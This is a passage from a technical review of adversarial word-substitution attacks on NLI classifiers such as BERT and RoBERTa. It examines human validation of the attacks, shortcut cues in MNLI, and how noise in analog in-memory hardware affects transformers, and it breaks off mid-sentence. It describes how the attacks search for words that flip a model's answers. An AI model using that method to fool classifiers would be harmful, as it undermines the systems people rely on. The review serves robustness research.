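| MNLI | BERT-ATTACK | 7.9% / 11.9% | 8.8% / 7.9% | 19 / 44 |

TextFooler flipped about 96% of BERT's correct answers on SNLI and 89% on MNLI by altering the hypothesis. BERT-ATTACK flipped 92% and 91%. An MNLI hypothesis has 11 words on average, of which BERT-ATTACK usually changed just one and TextFooler fewer than two. The two attacks differ more on premises, where TextFooler changed between five and six words out of 21 and still succeeded less often than BERT-ATTACK.

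Higher accuracy on clean text gave little protection against attack. Under TextFooler, the accuracy of ESIM, a recurrent network from before BERT, fell from 77.6% to 7.7% on MNLI, about the same as BERT's accuracy after the attack. The larger version of BERT fell from 86.4% to 13.2% under BERT-ATTACK.

### What human judges made of the altered text

To test whether altered pairs keep their labels, Jin and colleagues had people label 100 SNLI pairs before and after TextFooler altered them, and the two labels agreed 85% of the time. *BERT-ATTACK* reports less consistent labels on MNLI, where the majority label of three judges matched the official label for 90% of original pairs but only 70% of altered pairs.

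The explanation given there is that premises and hypotheses share many words, so changing one of the shared words makes the pair hard to judge. That may well be right, but the attack is still a poor test of the model, because missing the original label is hardly an error when people can't recover it either.

If the 100 judged pairs are typical of BERT-ATTACK's successes on hypotheses, only 70% of those successes are model errors by the judges' standard. Counting only these gives a rough corrected success rate of about 64%, down from 91%. The judges also disagreed with the official label on 10% of the original pairs, and allowing for that raises the corrected rate to about 71%. Either rate would still be a serious weakness, though not a near-total failure.

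Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a much harsher conclusion. They did not study NLI. They ran four attacks on BERT models that classified news articles by topic (AG News) or reviews as positive or negative (Yelp). Besides TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, they tested PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and BAE, which resembles BERT-ATTACK but requires much higher sentence similarity.

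For each attack, crowdworkers rated 100 substitutions shown as word pairs without context and 100 shown inside an 11-word window of text with the changed word highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

Attacks on news articles and reviews usually change several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to get from single substitutions to whole attacks. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

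$$\hat{p}_{\text{valid}} = \sum_{i} \hat{p}(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

where $\hat{p}(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of single substitutions that people accept. With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With three changed words the chance is 1.4%.

| Attack | Success rate, AG News / Yelp | Substitutions rated above 5 in context | Estimated valid attacks |
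|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% / 90% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65% / 92% | 13% | slightly fewer |
| BERT-ATTACK | 79% / 93% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14% / 32% | 3% | about 1% |

This is where the headline claim comes from: between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

The ratings themselves are hard to dismiss. Hauser and colleagues argue that earlier judges were lenient because they compared whole texts that differed in a few words, and nobody reads that closely. Showing people the changed word is the fairer test. (Crowdworkers need watching too. In a trial run, many agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning, and the instructions had to be rewritten.)

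The estimate for whole attacks is less reliable than the one for single words. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think this makes their estimate too high, partly because several changes together look worse than each one alone. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose a quarter of the attacked texts contain only acceptable substitutions and the rest contain only unacceptable ones. Then 25% of substitutions are acceptable and 25% of attacks are valid, however many words they change, while the formula gives 1.6% for attacks that change three. Real texts presumably fall somewhere between this case and independence, so the true share of valid TextFooler attacks could be well above the estimated 4%.

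The attack's settings also affect the results. Jin and colleagues describe a word-similarity cutoff of 0.7, whereas Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with 0.5, which allows worse synonyms. Preserving a text's meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving its label. An article about a football match is still a sports article after several clumsy substitutions, so a model that classifies it as business is wrong.

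Despite these objections, separate evidence supports the main point that the very high success rates evidently depend on permissive limits. TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version with the previous version, not with the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, the success rate fell to 25% on AG News and 49% on Yelp. Raising the cutoffs to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the rates further, to 8% and 11%.

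In an earlier human evaluation, published in 2020, John Morris and colleagues also found that attacks often change a sentence's meaning. They recommended minimum similarity scores of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues consider these cutoffs too strict, since their own crowdworkers accepted some substitutions that scored lower.

The compounding mostly doesn't carry over to NLI, because attacks on hypotheses change only one or two words. If TextFooler's 24% applied to NLI, between 6% and 24% of its attacks would be valid by Hauser and colleagues' definition. But NLI also has a problem that news topic classification doesn't.

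### Why entailment is a hard case

Jin and colleagues found that some of the sentences their attack altered no longer had the same correct label. For example, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", the correct label becomes neutral. A model that switches its answer to neutral is correct, but the switch is counted as a successful attack.

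Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would almost never change the sentiment. In NLI, a word substitution can change the label, depending on whether it is in the premise or the hypothesis and whether it makes that sentence narrower or broader. A narrower sentence is true in fewer situations. "A girl is running" is narrower than "a kid is running", and "a person is running" is broader.

| Change | If the label was entailment | If the label was contradiction |
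|---|---|---|
| Narrower hypothesis | may change | stays |
| Broader hypothesis | stays | may change |
| Narrower premise | stays | stays |
| Broader premise | may change | may change |

For neutral pairs, every change except a broader premise can alter the label. Similarity scores can't distinguish broader replacements from narrower ones, because "kid" is exactly as close to "girl" as "girl" is to "kid". A stricter cutoff would remove bad synonyms, but it would still accept or reject both of these swaps together, even when only one is harmful.

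A single changed word in the premise can have the same effect. *BERT-ATTACK* presents this case as a success:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Some rooms have balconies. | All of the rooms have balconies off of them. | contradiction |
| Altered | Many rooms have balconies. | (unchanged) | neutral |

In everyday speech, "some rooms" suggests "not all of them", which is presumably why the original pair is labeled contradiction. Read literally, though, "some" and "many" are both compatible with "all", so neutral is a defensible answer to both the original and the altered pair. It's hard to say what the model did wrong, apart from being inconsistent about a convention on which people also differ.

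The same doubt applies to transfer between models. The larger BERT had 43% accuracy on MNLI pairs that BERT-ATTACK had altered to fool the smaller one, and both attack papers found that altered text transfers better in NLI than in text classification. The models may share a weakness, but some alterations may also have changed the correct label. Every competent model should then give the new answer, which would be counted as a successful transfer. Having people relabel the transferred pairs would show how much of the transfer comes from changed labels.

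### What a BERTScore of 0.89 guarantees

GBDA has no synonym list and relies on its BERTScore penalty to preserve meaning. BERTScore matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other sentence and gives rare words extra weight. Both features suit NLI poorly, because common words such as "no", "all" and "some" often decide the label.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The room has no sofa". Let "sofa" carry half the total weight and "no" a tenth, and let every unchanged word match its counterpart at 0.97. Replacing "sofa" with "couch", at a match of 0.85, gives

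$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.91.$$

Replacing "no" with "a", at a match of only 0.6, gives

$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \approx 0.93.$$

The edit that reverses the meaning scores higher than the one that preserves it. The numbers are invented, but the calculation uses the score's actual formula.

A GBDA premise that reads "Dodo want go see see sights" has a reported BERTScore of 0.89. It could score well because "want", "go", "see" and "sights" are all there to be matched. The repeated "see" doesn't lower the score by itself, because the score measures only whether each original token has a counterpart. How a person would label the pair depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that somebody wants to go sightseeing, most readers would probably still answer entailment. If it concerns who wants to go, or whether the speaker is asking or telling, the premise no longer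 gives the answer and readers would have to guess. A score of 0.89 therefore doesn't show whether the label stayed the same, changed, or can no longer be sensibly assigned.

Lammie and colleagues, who used GBDA to attack RoBERTa, claim only that the BERTScore penalty enforces "some degree of semantic equivalence". They also inspected adversarial examples by hand and capped the strength of each attack at the point where the correct label began to change. This is a better safeguard than the score alone, but because the cap applies to the attack as a whole, it does not guarantee that every altered pair keeps its correct label.

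### A comparison of newer models

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, compared BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text. They report that TextFooler flipped 93.75% of BERT's correct answers, while BERT-ATTACK never succeeded against RoBERTa and TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient.

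The evidence is far too thin to establish how often attacks succeed against NLI models. The tasks tested were sentiment classification and question answering, not NLI. RoBERTa's 0% attack success rate is based on only seven inputs, because the model got the other 13 of 20 wrong before any attack. Zero successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 35%. RoBERTa's clean accuracy is also reported as 35% in one table and 20% in another. BERT's clean accuracy was 48% on a sentiment task with two possible answers, about what guessing would achieve, so it isn't clear that the model had learned the task.

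These results are also hard to reconcile with those of GBDA, which fooled RoBERTa on MNLI nearly every time without access to its weights. But success rates vary with the task. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports rates of 57% to 67% for TextFooler against BERT on two of its classification datasets, well below the figures on NLI.

### Accuracy without the nouns

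Other work tests models on text so badly damaged that people can no longer do the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole classes of words from NLI pairs, or shuffled the words, and measured how much of their accuracy fine-tuned encoders and eight large language models kept.

The experiments used MNLI and ANLI. ANLI was built in three rounds by asking people to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model. This was meant to leave fewer superficial clues to the answer.

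To compare systems with different clean accuracy, they measured the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, one in three for NLI. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on clean MNLI and 72.8% with every noun removed, so it kept (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
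|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 46% | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 42% | 21% |

(The RoBERTa in the ANLI column is a larger version that was also trained on ANLI. For the other models, the figures correct for a tendency to fall back on one answer when the text is damaged. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs.)

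The four open-weight language models in the table (OLMo 3 in two sizes, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) kept 47–70% on MNLI without nouns and only 14–29% on ANLI. A 125-million-parameter encoder and models hundreds of times its size show the same pattern. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This result comes from one model on 400 pairs per corpus, scored on raw accuracy, so it is only weak evidence.

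Memorisation does not seem to explain the robustness, although MNLI has been on the web for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version and found 21% of MNLI's premises there, against 72% for ANLI's first round. If exposure produced the robustness, ANLI should have been the easier corpus. Robustness was also no higher on pairs whose premises appeared in the data than on the rest.

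The better explanation is that models use shortcuts. When crowdworkers wrote contradictions for MNLI, they often used words like "not" and "never", and a model can learn to predict contradiction when one appears. A simple classifier that isn't given the premise labels 54.3% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and about 43% of ANLI pairs. These cues are mostly function words, so they remain when the nouns are removed.

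To test this, the researchers built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the pairs without cues (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, and the cues therefore gone, all seven models tested kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%).

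The new set is small, most of its pairs were checked by one volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer, which could account for some of the difference. But the reversal is hard to explain unless the models use shortcuts. They may still be able to do the inference, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs without cues.

### What this means for MNLI as a test of robustness

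Removing the nouns often makes it impossible to know the answer. A model that still gives the official label is then reacting to how the hypothesis was written, so keeping 70% of its performance without nouns does not show that it is robust. A model that relies on a few cue words would be expected to keep its answer when most of the meaning is gone, and also to change its answer when an attack preserves the meaning.

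MNLI hypotheses may also be easier to attack than premises because they contain the cues. A direct test would split the pairs by whether the hypothesis-only classifier gets them right and compare attack success rates between the two groups. Until someone runs this test, a success rate on MNLI is best read as measuring the model and the corpus together. A change in robustness on MNLI might partly be a change in how the model handles those cues, so it would be more convincing if it also appeared on ANLI.

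Another reason to distinguish corruption from attack is that noun removal applies the same rule to every pair, whatever the model does, while an attacker tries many changes and keeps the ones that work. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random damage and still fail when an attacker picks the right word.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-guided token substitutions with random ones in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, two families of models that predict the next token. They used encyclopedia text, not NLI data. They chose positions at random, substituted tokens picked with the help of gradients, as in HotFlip, and then tried random tokens at the same positions.

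With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's average loss per token rose from 3.92 to 4.81 for random tokens and to 5.38 for tokens chosen by the attack. At 30%, it rose to 8.52 and 11.03, respectively. Chosen tokens raised the loss more in all six models tested, but in GPT-2 random tokens produced roughly 60–65% of the increase that chosen tokens did. Some increase is appropriate, because the loss is measured on the altered text itself and a good model should assign nonsense a low probability.

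Chan and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 at 30% substitution, chosen tokens moved the layers' internal vectors further from their clean values than random tokens did. Random token and random word substitutions changed GPT-2's generated text by about the same amount, but the loss was much higher with token substitutions. Untargeted synonym replacement raised the loss less than any other kind of substitution they tried, which suggests that TextFooler is effective because of its search, not because it uses synonyms.

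The controls in the older NLI experiments varied which words the attack changed but still let it search for the most damaging replacement. When BERT-ATTACK started with the least important words in MNLI instead of the most important, BERT's accuracy still fell to 27.2%, compared with 7.9% under the normal attack. A search over replacements is therefore enough to flip most of the model's correct answers, even when the positions are badly chosen.

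## What noise does an analog chip add to a transformer's computation?

An analog chip makes errors in the multiplications that turn one layer's vectors into the next, whereas attackers and noun removal change the input.

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying vectors by fixed weight matrices. An ordinary processor stores the weights in a separate memory and must fetch them before multiplying, which takes time and energy. Analog in-memory computing avoids this step by multiplying inside the memory itself, but the results are approximate.

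### Multiplying with currents

The memory is a crossbar array, a grid of wires with a programmable device at each crossing. On the chip that Lammie and colleagues used, the devices are phase-change memory (PCM). A current pulse melts a small region of the material, which cools into a glassy state that conducts poorly. The size of this region sets the device's conductance, which can vary continuously.

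By Ohm's law, a voltage $V$ across a device with conductance $G$ drives a current $GV$, so each device multiplies two numbers. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents flowing into a shared wire add up. If the chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows, the total current in a column is a sum of products, which is one entry of a matrix-vector product. All the columns compute their entries at once. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the inputs into voltages, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn the column currents back into numbers.

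A conductance can't be negative, so the chip stores positive and negative weights on separate devices and subtracts one current from the other. As an example, take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a weight of 1 corresponds to 25 microsiemens (μS) and an input of 1 to 0.2 volts, then an output of 1 is a current of 5 microamperes (μA). The weights become 20, −10, 7.5 and 12.5 μS. The first output is 20 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1 = 3 μA, which represents 0.6, and the second is 7.5 × 0.2 + 12.5 × 0.1 = 2.75 μA, which represents 0.55.

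Suppose the chip wrote the conductances slightly wrong, as 20.9, −9.4, 6.9 and 13.1 μS, and they shift to 21.1, −9.5, 6.8 and 13.2 μS during this multiplication. The circuits at the ends of the columns then add −0.15 and +0.20 μA, and an 8-bit ADC rounds each result to the nearest 1/64.

| Stage | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.00 μA | 2.75 μA |
| With writing errors | 3.24 μA | 2.69 μA |
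| With fluctuations during the multiplication | 3.27 μA | 2.68 μA |
| With circuit noise | 3.12 μA | 2.88 μA |
| After the ADC | 0.625 | 0.578 |

The error vector is about 5% as long as the correct output vector. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) report a typical figure of about 15% for their simulated PCM array, roughly what digital hardware would produce if it kept only 4 bits per number.

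Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, write the whole computation as

$$y = Q_{\text{ADC}}\left((W + \Delta W) \cdot Q_{\text{DAC}}(x) + \epsilon_{\text{out}}\right).$$

Here $Q_{\text{DAC}}$ and $Q_{\text{ADC}}$ are the rounding steps at the two converters, $\Delta W$ is the combined error in the weights, and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is the noise added to the column currents.

A weight matrix is often too big for one array. RoBERTa's smaller version has 768-by-768 matrices, each of which fills nine 256-by-256 arrays, and digital circuits add the partial results. Softmax, normalisation and, in practice, the embedding table also stay digital. (Rasch and colleagues placed 85 million of BERT's 108 million parameters on simulated arrays, and the remaining 23 million is about the size of the table.) A perturbation of the embeddings therefore enters the model before the first analog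 multiplication.

### Five sources of error

| Source | Random? | When it changes | Does the error grow with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | yes | only when the chip rewrites the weights | yes |
| Read noise | yes | during operation | yes |
| Output noise | yes | at every multiplication | no |
| Drift | partly | gradually after writing | yes |
| Converter rounding | no | the same value always rounds the same way | no, unless the value is out of range |

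The last column follows from the formula, since $\Delta W$ multiplies the input and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ does not. If the inputs in the example were half as large, the conductance errors would also halve, but the circuits would still add −0.15 and +0.20 μA to a signal half the size.

The source of the noise affects accuracy, even when the average error is the same size. Rasch and colleagues trained networks to tolerate noise, then increased one source at a time until the overall multiplication error rose from 15% to 20%. Output noise and coarser converters reduced accuracy the most, while errors in the weights reduced it much less.

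**Programming noise** arises because nobody can set a conductance exactly. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) set each conductance in repeated steps, reducing the standard deviation of the error to below 1.2 μS on a scale of 0 to 25 μS. The error stays fixed after programming, so the chip applies the same slightly wrong weights to every input.

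**Read noise** is the fluctuation of a conductance after it has been written. Some of it is 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, and some is random telegraph noise, which jumps suddenly between levels. The slow fluctuations persist from one multiplication to the next, so treating read noise as a fresh draw each time is a simplification. Lammie and colleagues simplify further by combining read noise and circuit noise into one output term of fixed size in their chip model. In their simulations, this noise therefore does not grow with the input, although physical read noise does.

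**Output noise** comes mainly from the amplifiers and other circuits at the ends of the columns. Lammie and colleagues also count some small systematic effects, such as voltage lost along the wires, as output noise because these effects look random from outside.

**Drift** is the gradual loss of conductance in PCM after writing:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

The average exponent $\nu$ in Joshi and colleagues' devices was about 0.06, so a conductance measured 25 seconds after writing falls by about 20% in the first 1,000 seconds and by about 39% in a day. They wrote the weights of a small image classifier onto a chip, read them back at intervals and ran the rest of the network in software. Without correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell within about 1,000 seconds from 93.75% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

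A simple correction prevents most of this loss. The chip measures the total current through some columns at a fixed voltage, compares it with the total measured just after the weights were written, and rescales the outputs of the whole array. With this correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day. However, the devices drift at different rates, and a single scale factor can't correct for that variation.

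**Converter rounding** is the only source of error an outsider could predict exactly from the design. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so widening its range makes each step coarser, while narrowing it cuts off large values. Ordinary processors also round, but they don't have the other four errors.

### Training a model to expect the noise

Ordinary training gives a model no reason to tolerate errors in its own weights. Hardware-aware training simulates those errors while the model learns. In Joshi and colleagues' recipe, training starts from a finished model and repeats these steps:

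1. Add random Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 3.8% of the largest weight in the layer, a figure that matches the measured error of the chip.
2. Compute the loss with the noisy weights.
3. Compute the gradient with the original weights and update those weights.
4. Clip any outlying weights, because the largest weight sets the scale for the whole layer.

Since the noise is different at every step, training favours weights that still work when each one is slightly wrong. In simulated transfers to PCM, the image classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, less than 0.2 percentage points below its digital accuracy. The method needs only a rough description of the noise, so the same trained model can run on many chips.

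Later recipes simulate more of the hardware. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* (Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, 2022) adds read noise, output noise, 8-bit inputs and 10-bit outputs. It leaves out drift because drift's dependence on time is hard to build into the training loss.

Rasch and colleagues simulated the effect on transformers. When they put an ordinarily trained BERT onto the arrays, its error rate at detecting paraphrases rose from 14.6% to 22.9% an hour after programming. With hardware-aware training, BERT's average error over eight tasks from GLUE, the benchmark collection that includes MNLI, was 17.6%, compared with 17.5% in floating point. After a simulated year it was 18.0%. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, did worse. Its error rose from 19.5% to 20.5% after an hour and 22.2% after a year.

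Training with simulated noise works less well when the real noise differs greatly from it. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers at noise levels that spanned a factor of 30. The ceiling for comparison was the accuracy of models trained separately for each level. Measured by the area under the accuracy curve, a model trained at one fixed level achieved 72.3% of the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on a harder dataset. Drawing the noise level at random during training raised these figures to 97.3% and 89.9%. Joshi and colleagues had found that a fairly broad range of training noise worked about equally well, but their target was one chip with known errors, so the mismatch was much smaller.

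### Accuracy on MNLI without an attacker

Rahman and Qian measured how much accuracy transformers lose on simulated analog hardware without special training. They took trained models, replaced every linear layer with an analog version, and ran the ordinary test data. They used AIHWKIT, IBM's open-source toolkit, which simulates arrays of PCM and similar devices.

The main configuration used weight noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum conductance, read noise of 0.0175 and output noise of 0.04. It also included AIHWKIT's calibrated PCM model of programming noise, read noise and drift at normal strength, with a correction for drift. Each result is an average over three runs.

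| Model | MNLI accuracy, digital | MNLI accuracy, analog | Loss, digital | Loss, analog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 80% | 79% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BERT | 84% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa | 91% | 89% | 0.48 | 1.40 |

(DistilBERT is a compressed BERT. DeBERTa, tested here in its large version, is a later encoder that keeps information about a word's content separate from its position.)

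The drops are small. For BERT and DistilBERT, a one-point loss is not much larger than the reported variation between runs, which is up to half a point.

The noise damages DeBERTa more than its accuracy suggests. The noisy model still gets 89% of the test pairs right, but its loss is 1.40. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the test pairs, and a model that gave each of the three labels equal probability would do better, at 1.10. The loss on a correct answer cannot exceed 1.10, because the winning label always has at least a third of the probability. The wrong answers must therefore have an average loss of at least 3.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the correct label. The noise evidently made DeBERTa give much less probability to its right answers, much more to its wrong ones, or both. Accuracy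 does not measure the gaps between the label scores, which are what a gradient-based attacker works on.

MNLI is also a fairly easy case for analog hardware. On SQuAD, where a model must find the exact words in a passage that answer a question, RoBERTa's word-overlap score fell from 95 to 89. Losses grew with input length, exceeding five points for BERT and RoBERTa on inputs of 257 to 320 tokens, whereas a typical MNLI pair has only about 30 words.

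Two small generative models behaved similarly on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At the standard noise level, Phi-3-mini and LLaMA-3.2-1B each lost 2.6 points. They lost 1.3 and 1.4 points when the weight and output noise was halved, and 7.1 and 6.4 points when it was doubled.

*Attention Under Attack* tested the models on ordinary sentences and did not attack them. The noise was equally likely to push a score towards the correct label or away from it, so RoBERTa's 85% doesn't measure how it would respond to a hypothesis altered to fool it. The figure does show the loss in clean accuracy that would have to be weighed against any protection the noise provided.

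The size of that loss is also uncertain. BERT lost one point here without retraining, while Rasch and colleagues' BERT lost about eight on paraphrase detection, but the tasks and noise settings differ. Rahman and Qian also don't say how long after programming they tested the models, so their results include an unknown amount of drift.

### Why attention is the weak point

In self-attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how heavily the second token's value counts in the first token's output. Each block also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately.

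Rahman and Qian added noise to one type of layer at a time to find which was most sensitive. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the query, key and value matrices. The feed-forward layers were more robust, and the matrix that combines the results of attention was in between.

They conclude that noise mainly disrupts where the model attends. An error in a query or key can do this, because softmax turns differences between match scores into ratios of attention. But this doesn't explain why the value matrices are sensitive, since they determine what a token passes on and don't affect where attention goes within that layer.

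They also compared the attention patterns of the digital and analog versions of RoBERTa on question answering. The patterns differed more in the later layers, and more heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) widened their attention on the analog version than narrowed it. Later layers receive inputs that already contain the errors of every earlier layer, so the larger differences there do not mean that those layers are more sensitive.

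This has led to a form of hardware-aware training that corrects the attention directly. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027), in *ABNAT*, a paper for a conference in 2027, keep a clean, frozen copy of a model as a teacher and train a noisy copy as its student. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 3\,L_{\text{logits}} + 50\,L_{\text{attn}}.$$

The task loss penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{logits}}$ penalises differences between the student's and teacher's output probabilities, and $L_{\text{attn}}$ penalises differences between their attention patterns. The method uses the teacher only in training, so it adds no overhead when the chip runs the model.

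The largest gain was for a small image transformer in simulation. At the highest noise level, it reached 58.9% accuracy with ordinary noise training and 70.1% with ABNAT, the 11.28-point improvement that Yao and colleagues highlight. Adding only the output comparison to noise training gave 62.5%, so attention accounts for 7.7 of those points.

The results for language are much less useful in practice. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. At the same noise level, matching attention reduced perplexity from 7,682 to 1,813 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia and from 2,330 to 941 for the 2.8-billion-parameter version. The relative improvement is large, but a language model with a perplexity of 941 is still close to useless. They did not test NLI.

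### Models that write text

RoBERTa answers after a single pass through the network, whereas a generative model makes a series of passes, and a mistake in an early pass can cause errors in all the later ones. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, argue that the order in which a model generates text affects how far such mistakes spread.

An autoregressive model writes from left to right and cannot change a token once it has written it. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. If noise makes the wrong word slightly more likely at an uncertain position, the diffusion model can leave that position blank until the surrounding words make clear which word belongs there.

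Feng and colleagues first tested a simpler explanation, that the errors might average out if the noise changed in every round. They compared weights whose errors stayed the same throughout with weights whose errors they redrew each round, and found no systematic advantage from redrawing. They then forced the models to fix a token early or late. Moving that decision from round 0 to round 8 reduced the share of later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265 in a 45-million-parameter model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in a 125-million-parameter model. This supports their explanation, though they accept that the timing of decisions may not be the only cause.

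The hardware was a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory instead of PCM. Only the linear multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers ran on the chips, and digital hardware did the rest.

| Size | Model type | Digital | With analog chips | Noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | autoregressive | loss 3.412 | 3.451 | 0.19 |
| 45 million | diffusion | loss 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.27 |
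| 125 million | autoregressive | loss 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.28 |
| 125 million | diffusion | loss 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.58 |
| 8 billion | Llama-3, autoregressive | 74.8% correct | 51.2% | 0.03 |
| 8 billion | LLaDA, diffusion | 70.2% correct | 62.8% | 0.09 |

The 8-billion-parameter models solved school mathematics problems. The last column gives the noise level at which quality falls by 2%. The claim that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times more weight noise comes from the ratios in this column, which range from 1.4 at 45 million parameters to 3 at 8 billion. Feng and colleagues call the 2% thresholds provisional.

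The comparison between the two largest models, Llama-3 and LLaDA, is the least controlled because they had different training data and received different numbers of worked examples in their prompts. The result also depends on how many rounds LLaDA gets. With 256 rounds, as in the table, it lost 10.5% of its digital score, but with 64 it lost 40.4%, more than Llama-3's 31.6%. With 512 it lost 3.9%, but used nearly eight times as much energy as with 64. The two pairs of smaller models are better matched, and the diffusion model lost less in both.

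None of this protects an NLI classifier like RoBERTa, which writes no tokens and so has no decisions to delay.

### Which inputs fail

Average accuracy also hides which inputs the noise affects. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, found that failures concentrate on inputs with high loss curvature, where a tiny change to the input greatly changes the gradient of the loss. They estimated curvature as

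$$\text{curv}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \nabla_x L(x + h v_i, y) - \nabla_x L(x, y) \right\rVert_2,$$

where each $v_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, $h$ is 0.001 and $n$ is 10. A loss that changes in a straight line around the input has a curvature of zero, however steep it is.

They computed this for images on ordinary digital models, sorted the images into ten equal groups by curvature, and simulated analog inference in AIHWKIT. They counted an image as a failure if the digital model classified it correctly and the analog one did not.

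| Network | Dataset | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.76% | 99.3% |

The first three rows show a strong relationship. The network in the last row had stopped working because it had neither hardware-aware training nor drift correction.

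High-curvature images were often blurred, partly hidden or taken from unusual angles. The model's confidence may simply have been lower on these images, and Sharma and colleagues don't compare curvature with confidence, which would be easier to compute. They also tested only image classifiers.

If the same pattern holds for sentence pairs, the pairs that a chip misclassifies without any attack would tend to be the borderline ones. Losing those pairs can lower the attack success rate without making the model more robust.

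## What did experiments with image classifiers on analog hardware find?

Analog errors usually lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs by a few points. That loss might be acceptable if the errors reduce an attacker's success by more. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, and it came from simulations until Lammie and colleagues ran one on a physical chip.

### Simulated arrays and an attacker who does not know about them

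Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated arrays of resistive memory (RRAM), which, like PCM, stores a weight as a conductance. The errors in these arrays came from the resistance of the wires and surrounding circuits and from the uneven response of the devices. Roy and colleagues measured the size of the errors with a non-ideality factor,

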